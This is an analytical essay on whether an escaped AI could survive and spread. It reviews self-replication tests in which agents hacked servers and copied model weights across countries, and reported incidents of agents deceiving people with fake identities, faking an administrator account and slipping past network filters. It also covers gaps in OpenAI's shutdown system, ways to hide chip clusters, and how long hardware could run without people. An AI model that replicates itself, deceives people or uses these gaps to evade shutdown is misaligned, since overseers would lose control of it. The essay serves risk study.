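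AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* updates the results to the third quarter of 2025. The leading models were still best at getting money and computing power, and weakest at getting copies to run on new machines and keeping them there. But according to AISI figures cited by Air and colleagues, success on self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI had not seen any model try to replicate without being prompted.

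RepliBench gives stronger evidence that a model can't escape than that it can. A model that fails an essential step probably can't replicate on its own, but one that passes every task separately may still fail to combine the steps.

Agents have since done some of these things outside simulations. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes three incidents in which agents got out of their test environments. In one, during a security test by AISI, agents invented human identities and used them to deceive people. In another, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki as a message board, and made an account that looked like the administrator's by swapping one letter for a near-identical Cyrillic one. Fooling people on a website is easier than passing a bank's identity check, but both help an escaping AI get accounts and assistance under a false name.

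### Testing the whole sequence

Air and colleagues tested whether agents could combine the steps. They told an agent to break into a server, copy a model onto it along with the software needed to run it, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered prompts. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse the task (29 of 36). Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 6% (2 of 36). OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded. GPT-5.4 refused more than half of its runs and succeeded in 33% of the rest.

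Most of the improvement came after the break-in. Opus 4 gained full control of the target server in all 36 of its runs, but transferred the weights in only 8. Opus 4.5 transferred them in 32 of 37 runs, but only 6 of those copies worked. Opus 4.6 was better at installing a large program on an unfamiliar machine and fixing whatever went wrong.

The researchers also let copies make further copies. They gave a single prompt to Qwen3.6-27B, a small model with published weights, running on a machine in Canada. The model broke into a server in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes to make, without human help, and the last one was ready to continue when the researchers stopped the experiment.

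Such chains were still unreliable. In more controlled tests, the larger Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs against the first server, 9% against the second and 6% against the third, excluding refusals. If each copy had only one attempt, all three hops would succeed in about one in a thousand chains.

The targets were also far easier than real ones. Air and colleagues built each server with one simple flaw, no defences, and login details that the agent could find once it was inside. They told the agent which machine to attack and made sure it had suitable chips. Few servers have such chips, and the researchers think the main difficulty in the real world would be finding ones that do and that are also reachable from the internet and weak enough to break into.

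The Claude and GPT agents could not reach their own weights, so they copied Qwen's. Opus 4.6 therefore showed that it could install a different model on a poorly protected server. It did not have to steal its own guarded weights from Anthropic, which would be the hardest step for a system trying to save itself.

Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes another test of the full sequence. The agent found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited those it found about 53% of the time, and then, with ready-made tools, copied itself 88% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about 37%.

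Real companies are also within reach. OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face over several days, and METR found that they coordinated the attack on a message board that nobody had authorised. The agents were not trying to replicate, but a company's live systems are a much harder target than Palisade's practice servers. A superintelligence would be better at hacking than any of these agents, so the weakness of Palisade's targets is little reassurance.

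### How far copies could spread

Palisade also built a public simulator that shows how many copies an agent might make if it did as well in the real world as in the laboratory. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that one Opus agent becomes 13,000 copies within twelve hours in the simulator. The number follows from compound growth. If every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes and 81% of attempts succeed, the population grows by a factor of 1.81 each round. Twelve hours allow sixteen rounds, and 1.81<sup>16</sup> is about 13,000.

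That calculation assumes every copy is as good as Opus 4.6. But the copies in the experiment ran Qwen's weights, and Qwen3.5-122B succeeded against the easiest server only 19% of the time. At that rate there would be fewer than a hundred copies after twelve hours, even if the original Opus agent kept making more.

The simulator also assumes that suitable machines never run out. Each copy of Qwen3.5-122B occupies two chips. At the simulated speed, copies would fill all of the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025 in less than a day, including the best defended. Palisade calls the result an upper limit and says that good defences would stop most attempts immediately. The result is a useful warning of how quickly copies could multiply while easy targets lasted, but it doesn't estimate how many easy targets there are.

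A small model might not need AI chips. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic in which researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. The model worked, but it ran at 0.39 tokens a second, according to *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026). A token is about three-quarters of a word, so a 300-word reply would take around 17 minutes.

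In a separate test on eight simulated devices, GLM-5.2, a much larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, spread to all eight in four trials out of five. Small models could do many of the steps but could not carry them out in sequence. Leaving notes for later copies raised their success at one stage from 45% to as much as 84%. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and thought that a population of them might double every few days. With a doubling time of three days, one infected device would become a million in two months.

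Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, called the experiment "engineered to succeed". According to Nolan, he objected that the researchers' own software had started the agents, the agents were told to spread, and the target machines needed no password. These are fair criticisms of the spreading test, and the researchers accept that its results are an upper bound.

For a superintelligence, though, the larger problem is that these devices are too weak. A trillion-parameter model would need at least 250 of the television boxes just to hold its weights, and home internet connections are far slower than the cables that join chips in a data centre. Shrinking a model can make it less reliable. In Saxton's own experiment, he put a one-billion-parameter model on a small computer that controls his lights and gave it a list of three devices. It tried to switch on a garage light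 that was not on the list and does not exist.

### The computing disadvantage

An escaped system would therefore have to rent, buy or steal real AI chips. METR studied this problem in a 2024 analysis, which Longterm Wiki reproduces. METR's researchers had expected rogue agents to struggle to earn money and to get chips without a legal identity, but they concluded that neither was a decisive barrier. They estimated, for example, that if agents captured 5% of the market in email scams against businesses, they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The researchers also concluded that agents could multiply until they did the work of thousands or even millions of people.

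Air and colleagues put the price of renting two 80-gigabyte H100 chips at $5–8 an hour. Thirteen chips, enough to hold the trillion-parameter model, would cost roughly $280,000 to $460,000 a year. An income of $300 million a year would rent about 9,000 to 14,000 chips, enough for several hundred copies. So an escaped system could probably afford to keep running, provided it could keep its income and its accounts.

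This casts some doubt on AI consultant Jeff Watkins's claim to Live Science that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos currently needs too many resources to replicate itself. Those needs are a good reason to doubt that such a model could move between hacked servers as Qwen did, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could run on rented machines, since customers routinely rent a few dozen chips.

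But 14,000 chips is less than 0.1% of those shipped by late 2025, and about a seventh of the 100,000-chip cluster in Meta's paper on hardware failures. The developer would still have its own data centres and could keep buying chips openly, so it could run more copies than the escaped system could, and train new models. An escaped copy without the resources to train a successor might soon face stronger AI systems that still worked for people.

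How much the escaped system's shortage of chips matters depends on whether people have another system of similar ability that they can trust. If the escaped system was only slightly better than its rivals, having a hundred times fewer chips would probably be decisive. If it was the only superintelligence, the developer might have plenty of chips but no comparable system it could safely run on them, since the original could have the same goals as the escaped copy. People would then have to rely on weaker models. The escaped system might also find ways to get more thinking out of each chip, which would narrow the gap as long as it kept those methods secret.

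A system would also need chips for the long scientific and engineering work of becoming self-sufficient. A copy running on a few thousand rented chips would do far less of the fast thinking that the argument for quick independence relies on, and some of that thinking would go to paying its bills and avoiding discovery.

### Staying in the data centre

A system that stayed in the developer's data centre would avoid most of these problems. It would not have to send a huge file past the company's defences or rent chips under a false name, and it would have the best chips, fast connections between them and technicians who replace whatever breaks. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that agents might set up an unauthorised deployment on the developer's own servers, perhaps using malicious software to gain more and more computing power.

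METR found in early 2026 that agents inside four leading companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security measures and monitoring. It expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to rise substantially within months. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored their agents. But they could withdraw at any point before approving the release of their information, and could remove private details from the public report, so METR's assessment depended partly on their goodwill.

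METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Two reviews it published that autumn are narrower, covering only Anthropic. The earlier one, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the company's own internal report. For the later one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR drew on much more private data. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. This is relevant to whether an AI would choose to stay or leave, because a developer has strong reason to give more chips to a system that does useful research, and such a system may get the chance to shape its successor.

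If the system stays, its developer can still switch it off or retrain it. In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-4 stays because its developer trusts it. A system that expected its developer to replace it next week would have much less to lose by leaving, even if it could then run on only a few rented chips.

A system might also do both, staying in the data centre while keeping a spare copy of its weights elsewhere. Storing weights is far cheaper than running them. A few ordinary hard drives can hold five terabytes, and storage needs no AI chips and almost no electricity. But a stored copy does nothing until a person or a program starts it on suitable hardware, so the system would still need a trustworthy accomplice or a smaller model to keep watch and start it.

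A system that wanted to become self-sufficient would usually do better to stay where it was, because people would pay for and build the chips, robots and data centres it needed. If it escaped, it would have to obtain these through false identities and hired strangers, with much less computing power and while its former developer looked for it. Escaping might save it from being switched off, but could easily add years to the time before it could do without people.

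## Could people shut down an AI that had spread?

While an AI system runs only in its developer's data centres, the developer can stop it by cutting off its computing power. Once copies run elsewhere, people have to find each one and then seize the machine or get its owner to switch it off. OpenAI has recently become much faster at stopping models in its own data centres, but nobody has a reliable way to remove copies from computers all over the world.

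### Inside the developer's data centres

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be training offline found a gap in the network's filters and sent a question to an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then suspended training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese summary of the company's account, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

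A trillion-parameter model could send out all its weights in less than two and a half hours over a one-gigabit connection. Neither report suggests that OpenAI's model tried to do this, and its internet access was limited. The same delay could have given a more capable and hostile system enough time to escape.

In November, OpenAI set out its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company now trains its strongest models without internet access and uses a central system to stop them. A companion article, *Control Room*, describes this system, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

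A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how this works. To stop a job, the monitors send its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job tries to run the model, the software checks whether it still has permission and refuses. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request, so an AI could not keep itself running just by disabling Control Room.

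In 35 seconds, a one-gigabit connection carries about 4.4 gigabytes, less than half a percent of a one-terabyte weights file. But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitoring program decides to stop the job. In September, most of the delay came between the alert and that decision. OpenAI had said in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it expected staff to pause any activity that looked like a breach of a critical security boundary unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The September run continued for five times that 30-minute limit.

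Control Room also works only on jobs that send it a permission request. A rogue deployment that ran the model with its own software would not send one, and blocking a model's output would not by itself stop a file transfer that the model had already started. Staff could still cut the power to the building, which makes a data centre the easiest place to stop an AI if people notice in time and are willing to lose the work it is doing for them.

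### Three ways to fight copies around the world

The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers the worst case, in which an AI has spread across the world and is about to cause a catastrophe. Vermeer looks for measures the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, and finds three, none of them reliable.

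The most destructive option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. The United States would explode nuclear warheads far above the ground, creating a pulse that induces high voltages in wires below. At its strongest, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which could ruin small electronic parts. But a windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold, and Vermeer suspects that large data centres would protect their contents well. Only setting off a real pulse would show how much equipment would survive.

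One explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one.

Such an attack could stop an AI by wrecking power lines even if its chips survived. It would also leave people without electricity, computers or telephones, which they would need if the AI restarted from backups. Other nuclear powers might mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear war and fire back. Vermeer suggests that if the authorities knew which data centres the AI was using, they would do better to cut the power there.

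Shutting down the internet would stop copies of the AI from spreading and working together, but would not delete any of them. Networks exchange announcements of which addresses they can reach, and one way to shut down most of the internet would be for all the largest networks to withdraw theirs at once. But most of these networks are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up new routes through smaller ones.

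A government could instead attack the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. This may be more practical, because nine of the twelve organisations that run the system's root servers are based in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, once stored copies of the records had expired. An AI could get round this by using the numerical addresses directly, since the names exist mainly for human convenience.

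Engineers could also disconnect the cables. Vermeer estimates that closing the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and disabling important groups of undersea cables would disrupt most traffic. But the world has more than a thousand exchange points, as well as satellites and private links, and he thinks it would be impossible to disconnect everything quickly enough to be useful.

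Any of these methods would disrupt banks, emergency services and the control systems of power and water companies. People would then have to hunt for the remaining copies without the internet. A shutdown would hurt an AI most if it paid for rented chips by working online, because it would lose that income. An AI that had its own machines and a supply of electricity could keep running.

Vermeer's last option is to send other AI systems after the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and run useless calculations, leaving the rogue AI less computing power. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Both would need to break into computers and stay there, and the vermin would have to keep changing to survive the rogue AI's counterattacks. A built-in off switch would let people get rid of the vermin afterwards, but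 the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

A hunter/killer AI, built to find and destroy a rogue AI, could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to get chips wherever it could. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown, but he calls these tools highly speculative. An AI independent enough to beat a rogue superintelligence might be impossible to control, but strict limits might make it lose.

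These are strong reasons not to count on an emergency response that the United States improvises alone, but they are weaker evidence about what many countries could do together if they had prepared. Vermeer excluded local measures and anything that required long negotiations, and he recommends agreeing on plans before a crisis so that such measures become available.

### Working out who is attacking

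Before a government could use any of these measures, it would have to know that an AI was responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played members of the committee that advises the American president on national security.

In the first turn, the United States suffered a huge cyberattack, and the participants had to advise the president even though the government could not tell who had launched it. In the second turn, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and damaging economies and armed forces, and nobody knew what they were trying to do. The participants then had to recommend goals and a response.

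They struggled to choose a response because the right one depended on who was attacking. The measures they favoured against China were incompatible with those they favoured against terrorists or a rogue AI. If the United States wrongly blamed China for an AI's attack, it would make an enemy of a country whose help it needed to shut down networks and search data centres. An AI that understood this would have a reason to leave false clues.

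Even once they knew the culprit, many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to agents that had already spread so far. They wanted a plan for identifying, tracking and shutting down infected systems, but said the United States had neither such a plan nor the means to carry it out. They also pointed out that most people who understand advanced AI work for private companies, and that the government would depend on the owners of infected networks for information.

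The scenario assumed that the agents had already spread widely, so the exercise does not show that they could. The exercise is better evidence that the American government was unprepared. More recent incidents suggest that AI attackers are hard to identify even when the attack is small. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics website, but the authorities did not hear about it until September, according to TechSpot. When the research group Transluce reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into an American government website, OpenAI did not confirm it.

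### Worms and hidden clusters

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, show how hard it is to remove software completely. The Conficker worm began to spread in November 2008 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier, and it infected millions of computers. One version could look for instructions at any of 50,000 new web addresses a day. Security companies and the organisations that manage internet addresses worked together across more than a hundred countries to block these addresses, and largely prevented the worm's makers from using the infected machines. But ten years later hundreds of thousands of computers still carried Conficker, because their owners had never removed it.

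A superintelligence could probably hide its files at least as well as Conficker did, but running them undetected would be harder. Conficker was smaller than a megabyte and worked on almost any old Windows computer without the owner noticing. A large model needs many AI chips that use a lot of electricity, and investigators could trace these through sales records, electricity bills, cloud computing accounts and heat.

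An AI would be more visible the more chips it used in one place. Epoch AI's estimate of 30 gigawatts for roughly 20 million chips works out at about 1.5 kilowatts a chip, including cooling and other overhead, compared with about 1.2 kilowatts for an average American home.

| AI chips in one place | What they could do | Power needed | Equivalent in American homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Hold one trillion-parameter model | 20 kilowatts | 16 |
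| 2,000 | Run Sable after its escape | 3 megawatts | 2,500 |
| 14,000 | Run about 1,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model | 21 megawatts | 17,500 |
| 200,000 | Run Sable on its first night | 300 megawatts | 250,000 |

A site that uses 20 kilowatts could pass for a small business, whereas one that uses 300 megawatts needs a large grid connection or its own power station. An AI could hide 14,000 chips by spreading them over a thousand sites, each with 14 chips and one copy of itself. The copies could work on separate jobs, but they would find it hard to train a new model together over ordinary internet connections.

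In a 2024 analysis of rogue replication, METR judged that the authorities could not practically find hidden computer clusters if the agents running them were as capable as human experts. Such agents could use fake companies, rent space in many countries and avoid careless mistakes. Smugglers already get AI chips into China despite American export controls, so purchase records do not always show where a chip is.

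METR's judgement is convincing for small clusters if human investigators do most of the searching. But defenders would have expert-level agents too, and could run far more of them. These agents could compare millions of electricity accounts with sales records and satellite images, which the police don't have enough people to do. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that AI now gives defenders an advantage over hackers, but that this may be temporary. Better network security would make it harder for an AI to steal chips, but would do less to expose one that rented them through an apparently honest business.

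Defenders might have more chips than a superintelligence but no equally capable AI they could trust. They would also need permission to search private buildings in every country where it might be hiding. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a different approach, in which people protect the systems an AI might attack instead of trying to confine it. If this worked, copies of the AI could survive without being able to do much harm. It would also protect against a government or company that used a superintelligence to seize power.

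### Time without power

Suppose an AI had a thousand hidden sites with 14 chips each, and defenders had a 99% chance of finding any given site. On average they would find 990 sites and take away 99% of the AI's computing power. But if the chances were independent, the probability of finding all thousand would be 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about one in 23,000, so the AI would almost certainly survive on at least one site.

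If people could easily eradicate an AI, it would have to become independent quickly or not at all. Being able to survive in ten hidden sites would give it less reason to hurry and so make a takeover more likely in the long run, but would not show that it could do without people in days or months.

With ten sites, the AI would have 140 chips, enough for about ten copies of a trillion-parameter model. To build an industry from there, it would have to earn money, acquire more chips and eventually control mines and factories. Its operations would become easier to find as they grew. Until it had its own power supply and machines to maintain it, the AI would also depend on electricity companies, whose workers could cut off its power without knowing it was there.

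## How long would its hardware run without human maintenance?

AI Impacts and Steven Byrnes both consider what would happen if every human vanished at once and left all the machines running. AI Impacts uses the scenario to argue that an AI that killed everyone would also destroy itself, while Byrnes uses it to argue that an AI could rebuild. Because the scenario leaves out human resistance, it isolates the questions of how long the machines would last and what an AI could do in that time.

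### The first week

Electricity would fail first, mostly because the power stations would be unattended rather than worn out. *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?* goes through the main types of power station. It is by SDStaff Una, an engineer who has spent many months in power-plant control rooms and answers readers' questions for the American column The Straight Dope.

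At most coal plants, bulldozers push coal from an outdoor pile onto a conveyor that fills bunkers. The bunkers hold 8 to 24 hours' supply, or a little more. The control room gets a critical alarm every one to three hours on average. Una expects many coal plants to shut themselves down within 12 to 18 hours. Gas plants store little or no fuel on site, and experts told Una that most pipelines would keep their pressure for only one to three days. Two nuclear operators guessed that a modern reactor might run for a few days to a week. A hydroelectric plant runs on water stored behind its dam and could last for days or weeks.

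The grid would collapse before most of these plants had to stop. Operators constantly match supply to demand, and when one plant shuts down, the imbalance can knock out others. During the North American blackout of August 2003, more than 265 power plants went down within a few hours, even though people were working to save them. Una guesses that without people, scattered blackouts would begin within four to six hours, and most of the United States and Canada would be dark within a day. The cartoonist Randall Munroe reached a similar conclusion in a video described in Laughing Squid's *When Would the Last Light Source Would Go Out*. Refrigerators and air conditioners would keep drawing power, though total demand would fall without people.

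These are an experienced engineer's guesses, made when coal supplied about half of American electricity. They also assume that nobody takes over from the operators, whereas an AI with access to the control systems could answer alarms and disconnect empty cities. According to Una, human operators with some warning would split the grid into separate islands, so one failure could not spread, and switch off alarms that might stop a plant unnecessarily. Nuclear plants could then run for a year or more before needing new fuel, and hydroelectric plants could run until an essential part broke.

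In 2003, operators saved a grid island of this kind in western New York. It supplied nearly 6,000 megawatts, enough to run about four million AI chips at 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling.

Coal plants could also last longer if something kept moving the coal. Una put their stocks at 45 to 60 days, but they had grown to about 120 days by August 2026, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). Software can't drive an ordinary bulldozer, though, so an AI would need robots or self-driving machines to use that coal.

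If people died over several months, as in the Sable story's pandemic, fuel deliveries might fail while many people were still alive. *Models for managing the impact of an epidemic* (2015) cites an estimate that refineries would have to close after losing 30% of their staff.

### Power without a grid

An AI that wanted more time would need a power source that did not depend on fuel deliveries or the grid. Munroe gives some examples in an article that a blog reposted as *The last human light* (2021). Diesel generators on remote islands would run until their tanks were empty. Geothermal plants use the Earth's heat, but according to the manual for one in Iceland, staff should change the gearbox oil and grease the motors every six months. Without that work, some plants might run for a few years before corrosion stopped them. Modern wind turbines can run for about three years without servicing,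 and solar panels can last for decades.

| Power source | Rough time with nobody there | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12–18 hours | Empty bunkers or unanswered alarms |
| Gas | 1–3 days | Falling pipeline pressure |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | Automatic shutdown |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Equipment failure |
| Diesel generator | Days to months | Empty fuel tank |
| Geothermal | Up to a few years | Corrosion |
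| Wind | About 3 years | Worn gearbox |
| Solar panels | About 30 years | Ageing panels, with the electronics failing sooner |

A data centre with its own gas turbines would run for only a few days, because the gas still comes through a pipeline. One with solar panels and batteries could run for years. National Geographic expects a well-designed microgrid to supply reliable power with little human control. Microgrids are small local networks that combine solar panels, wind turbines and storage.

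But solar panels take up a lot of space. A 400-watt panel in a sunny place produces perhaps 80 to 100 watts, averaged over day and night. One AI chip would need 15 to 20 panels, about enough to cover the roof of a house, plus batteries for the night. The thirteen chips that hold a trillion-parameter model would need roughly 200 to 250 panels. Few large data centres have enough solar panels on site to run all their chips, but an AI could keep a small fraction of the chips running and switch off the rest.

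### A solar panel and two robots

Byrnes debated the same thought experiment with a critic in the comments on his 2025 essay "Foom and Doom". The critic argued that an AI's robots, chips and solar cells depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it.

Byrnes replied with a scenario in which everyone on Earth drops dead, leaving one AI about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots remotely. Whenever the robots scavenge another chip and panel, the AI can start another copy of itself. The robots also build more robots from scavenged parts, and if one breaks, another repairs it. Byrnes asked what exactly would break within weeks or months.

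The critic answered that the power stations would fail, leaving the AI without electricity within two weeks. Byrnes pointed out that he had included the solar panel so that the AI would not need a grid. The critic, who had missed this, then agreed that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly.

The two disagreed about where the electricity came from, and each was largely right about the case they had in mind. An AI that relied on the public grid and had made no preparations would probably stop within days, but one with solar power could keep running. Byrnes admits that many home solar systems switch off when the grid does, but a good electrical engineer could get around this with car batteries and some wiring.

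Byrnes and the critic did not settle how long rebuilding would take. The critic guessed that an AI that had not automated the economy first would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before it could keep producing robots. Byrnes accepts that the AI would need a long time to be able to run a chip industry, even though he thinks a chip factory much simpler than today's would be enough. His example is therefore an argument that an AI could survive without people, not that it could quickly replace their industry.

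The example also assumes robots that can do the work. Byrnes notes that students have built crude remote-controlled robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal, so cheap hardware can do many household jobs when a capable mind controls it. But removing a chip from a liquid-cooled cabinet without damaging it takes more precision than vacuuming, and nobody has shown two robots building a third from scrap. If the robots broke down faster than they could repair each other, the AI would still have working chips but no way to replace them when they failed.

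Byrnes's AI also needs only one chip, because he expects future systems to use computing power far more efficiently. If it needed thirteen, the robots would have to find chips that were already connected, or move and reconnect whole servers, and the AI would need a much larger solar installation from the start.

### Inside the data centre

Once it had electricity, the AI would also need cooling. Pumps and chillers wear out, and sites that evaporate water would soon run short of it, since water treatment plants need nearly all their staff to operate. But chips slow down or switch off when they get too hot, which protects them from damage. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training a large language model, reports that training speed varied by 1–2% over the day because of the midday heat. An AI that had lost some of its cooling could run fewer chips or work only at night.

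Salpekar and colleagues also attributed only two of the 678 interruptions in the 32,000-chip training job they studied to cooling. They attributed 36 to network switches and cables and 30 to solid-state drives, some of them because of a software fault inside the drives. Cooling caused so few interruptions partly because Meta's staff maintained the equipment. Without them, a leak or a blocked filter might shut down a whole row of cabinets.

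The cables and switches inside the building should outlast most of the chips. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and their switches fail each month, and 0.051% of those switches have a critical error or crash. At those rates, less than 1% of each would fail in a year. The wider internet would fail when the grid did, so copies of the AI in different places might lose contact. Drive failures would matter little if the AI kept copies of its weights on many drives.

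Servers might fail less often in a data centre with no people in it. Microsoft sealed a set of servers in a steel capsule filled with nitrogen and left it on the seabed for two years. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. The researchers suspect this was because nitrogen is less corrosive than air and nobody was there to bump into the equipment.

That is good evidence that computers can run for two years untouched, but these were ordinary servers, which produce much less heat than AI chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) warns that losses could add up over longer periods, because nobody can repair a failed server until the capsule is raised. On land, robots could replace failed servers and reseal the room.

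### How quickly chips fail

Chip failures would gradually reduce the AI's computing power even if everything else worked. A commonly used estimate of the failure rate comes from Meta's 2024 training run, which used 16,384 chips. Over 54 days, faulty chips stopped the run 148 times and faults in the chips' attached memory stopped it 72 times, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*. Those 220 faults equal 1.3% of the number of chips, or about 9% a year.

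If a fleet loses a share r of its chips each year, the share left after t years is (1 − r)<sup>t</sup>. At 9% a year, half the chips would be gone after about seven years.

Higher estimates often count more than dead chips. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* gives one failure per 50,000 hours for each chip, or about 17% a year. This matches the rate of all unexpected interruptions in Meta's run, including those caused by software and cables. *ReviveMoE* cites a hardware failure rate of 2–5% a month from IBM. If these failures were all dead chips that nobody could repair, half the fleet would be gone in one to three years. But IBM's figure covers hardware failures in general, and some servers would need only a new part, which robots might be able to fit.

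Newer data don't clearly show whether chips have become more reliable. Salpekar and colleagues (2026) recorded 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, about 30% of them from faulty chips or their attached memory. If each server held eight chips, that is about 3% of chips a year. But the same paper's 100,000-chip cluster has a failure every 18 minutes. If chips and their memory caused 30% of those failures too, the rate would again be almost 9%.

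| Chips lost each year | Source of the rate | Half gone after | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | IBM's lower figure, 2% a month | 3 years | 9% | 1% |
| 9% | Meta's 2024 run | 7 years | 39% | 15% |
| 3% | Meta's newer job, at eight chips a server | 23 years | 74% | 54% |

All these rates probably overstate how many chips fail permanently, because a fault that interrupts training often leaves the chip usable. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such faults, reports that restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance, and 73% in a separate study of 256 chips. These shares include failures that had nothing to do with the chips, so they can't simply be subtracted from the 9%.

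*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the South Korean company Lablup, reports ten errors among 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips in 55 days, which would be 13% a year. But the recommended response to each error was to restart the program, reset the chip or reboot the server. Some of the chips may have needed replacing later, but the errors alone do not show that any had permanently failed.

### Five to seven years, or decades?

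Byrnes writes that AI chips reportedly last for decades, far longer than the five to seven years that AI Impacts gives them. Two facts help reconcile these claims. A fleet that loses 9% of its chips a year still has more than half of them working after seven years. Companies also retire working chips when newer ones do more computation with the same electricity, but an AI that could not buy new chips would have no reason to do that.

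The longest detailed record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer. According to *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023), it ran for nearly seven years, from 2012 to 2019, with its chips in heavy use. *SSH-Net* (2026) counts 19,319 chips in the cleaned data, of which 4,220, or 22%, had a serious failure. Most of these failures were memory errors, and in the rest the computer lost contact with the chip. Some chips were in use for only part of that time, so 22% may understate the risk over seven years. Even so, the record suggests that most chips last that long.

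Data from Titan also support Byrnes's suggestion that an AI could make chips last longer by keeping them clean and cool. Chips at the top of each cabinet failed sooner than those at the bottom, and *The Use of Variational Inference for Lifetime Data with Spatial Correlations* (2025) reports a link between failures and how well heat escaped from the room. An AI could also use its chips less heavily. *Carbon and Reliability-Aware Computing for Heterogeneous Data Centers* (2025) assumes in its model that heavier use wears servers out faster, but does not measure this.

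Ageing is the main reason to doubt the most optimistic figures. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) found that for one type of server, the failure rate rose by 2.8% between the second and third years and by 7.8% between the third and fourth. If chip failure rates rose by 7.8% every year, a fleet that began by losing 3% of its chips annually would be down to half after 13 years, compared with 23 at a constant rate. A fleet that began by losing 9% would be down to half after six years instead of seven. Decades of gentle use are plausible, but Nvidia's H100, the chip in Meta's 2024 training run, has been on sale only since 2022, so nobody knows how many will still work after twenty years.

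### How much computing would survive

Electricity would limit the AI before the number of chips did. If its robots could reach 1% of the roughly 20 million AI chips already shipped, or 200,000, running them all would take 300 megawatts, far more than a few robots could supply by moving solar panels around.

A solar farm with a peak output of 100 megawatts might average a little over 20 megawatts. With enough batteries, it could run about 14,000 chips, or 1,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model. The AI could keep the other 186,000 chips as spares. Even if the spares failed as fast as the chips in use, at 9% a year, it would still have 14,000 working chips after 28 years. If the failure rate also rose by 7.8% a year, the supply would last about 15 years. At a steady 2% a month, the lower of IBM's rates, it would last 11 years. Spares that were switched off and kept dry would probably last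 longer, since they would not be exposed to the heat of constant use.

Better software would let the AI run even longer on the same supply of chips. If every seven years the AI halved the computing power each copy needed, it could lose 9% of its chips a year and still run the same number of copies. Researchers have often improved efficiency faster than that, though an AI left with only 1,000 copies might find further gains harder.

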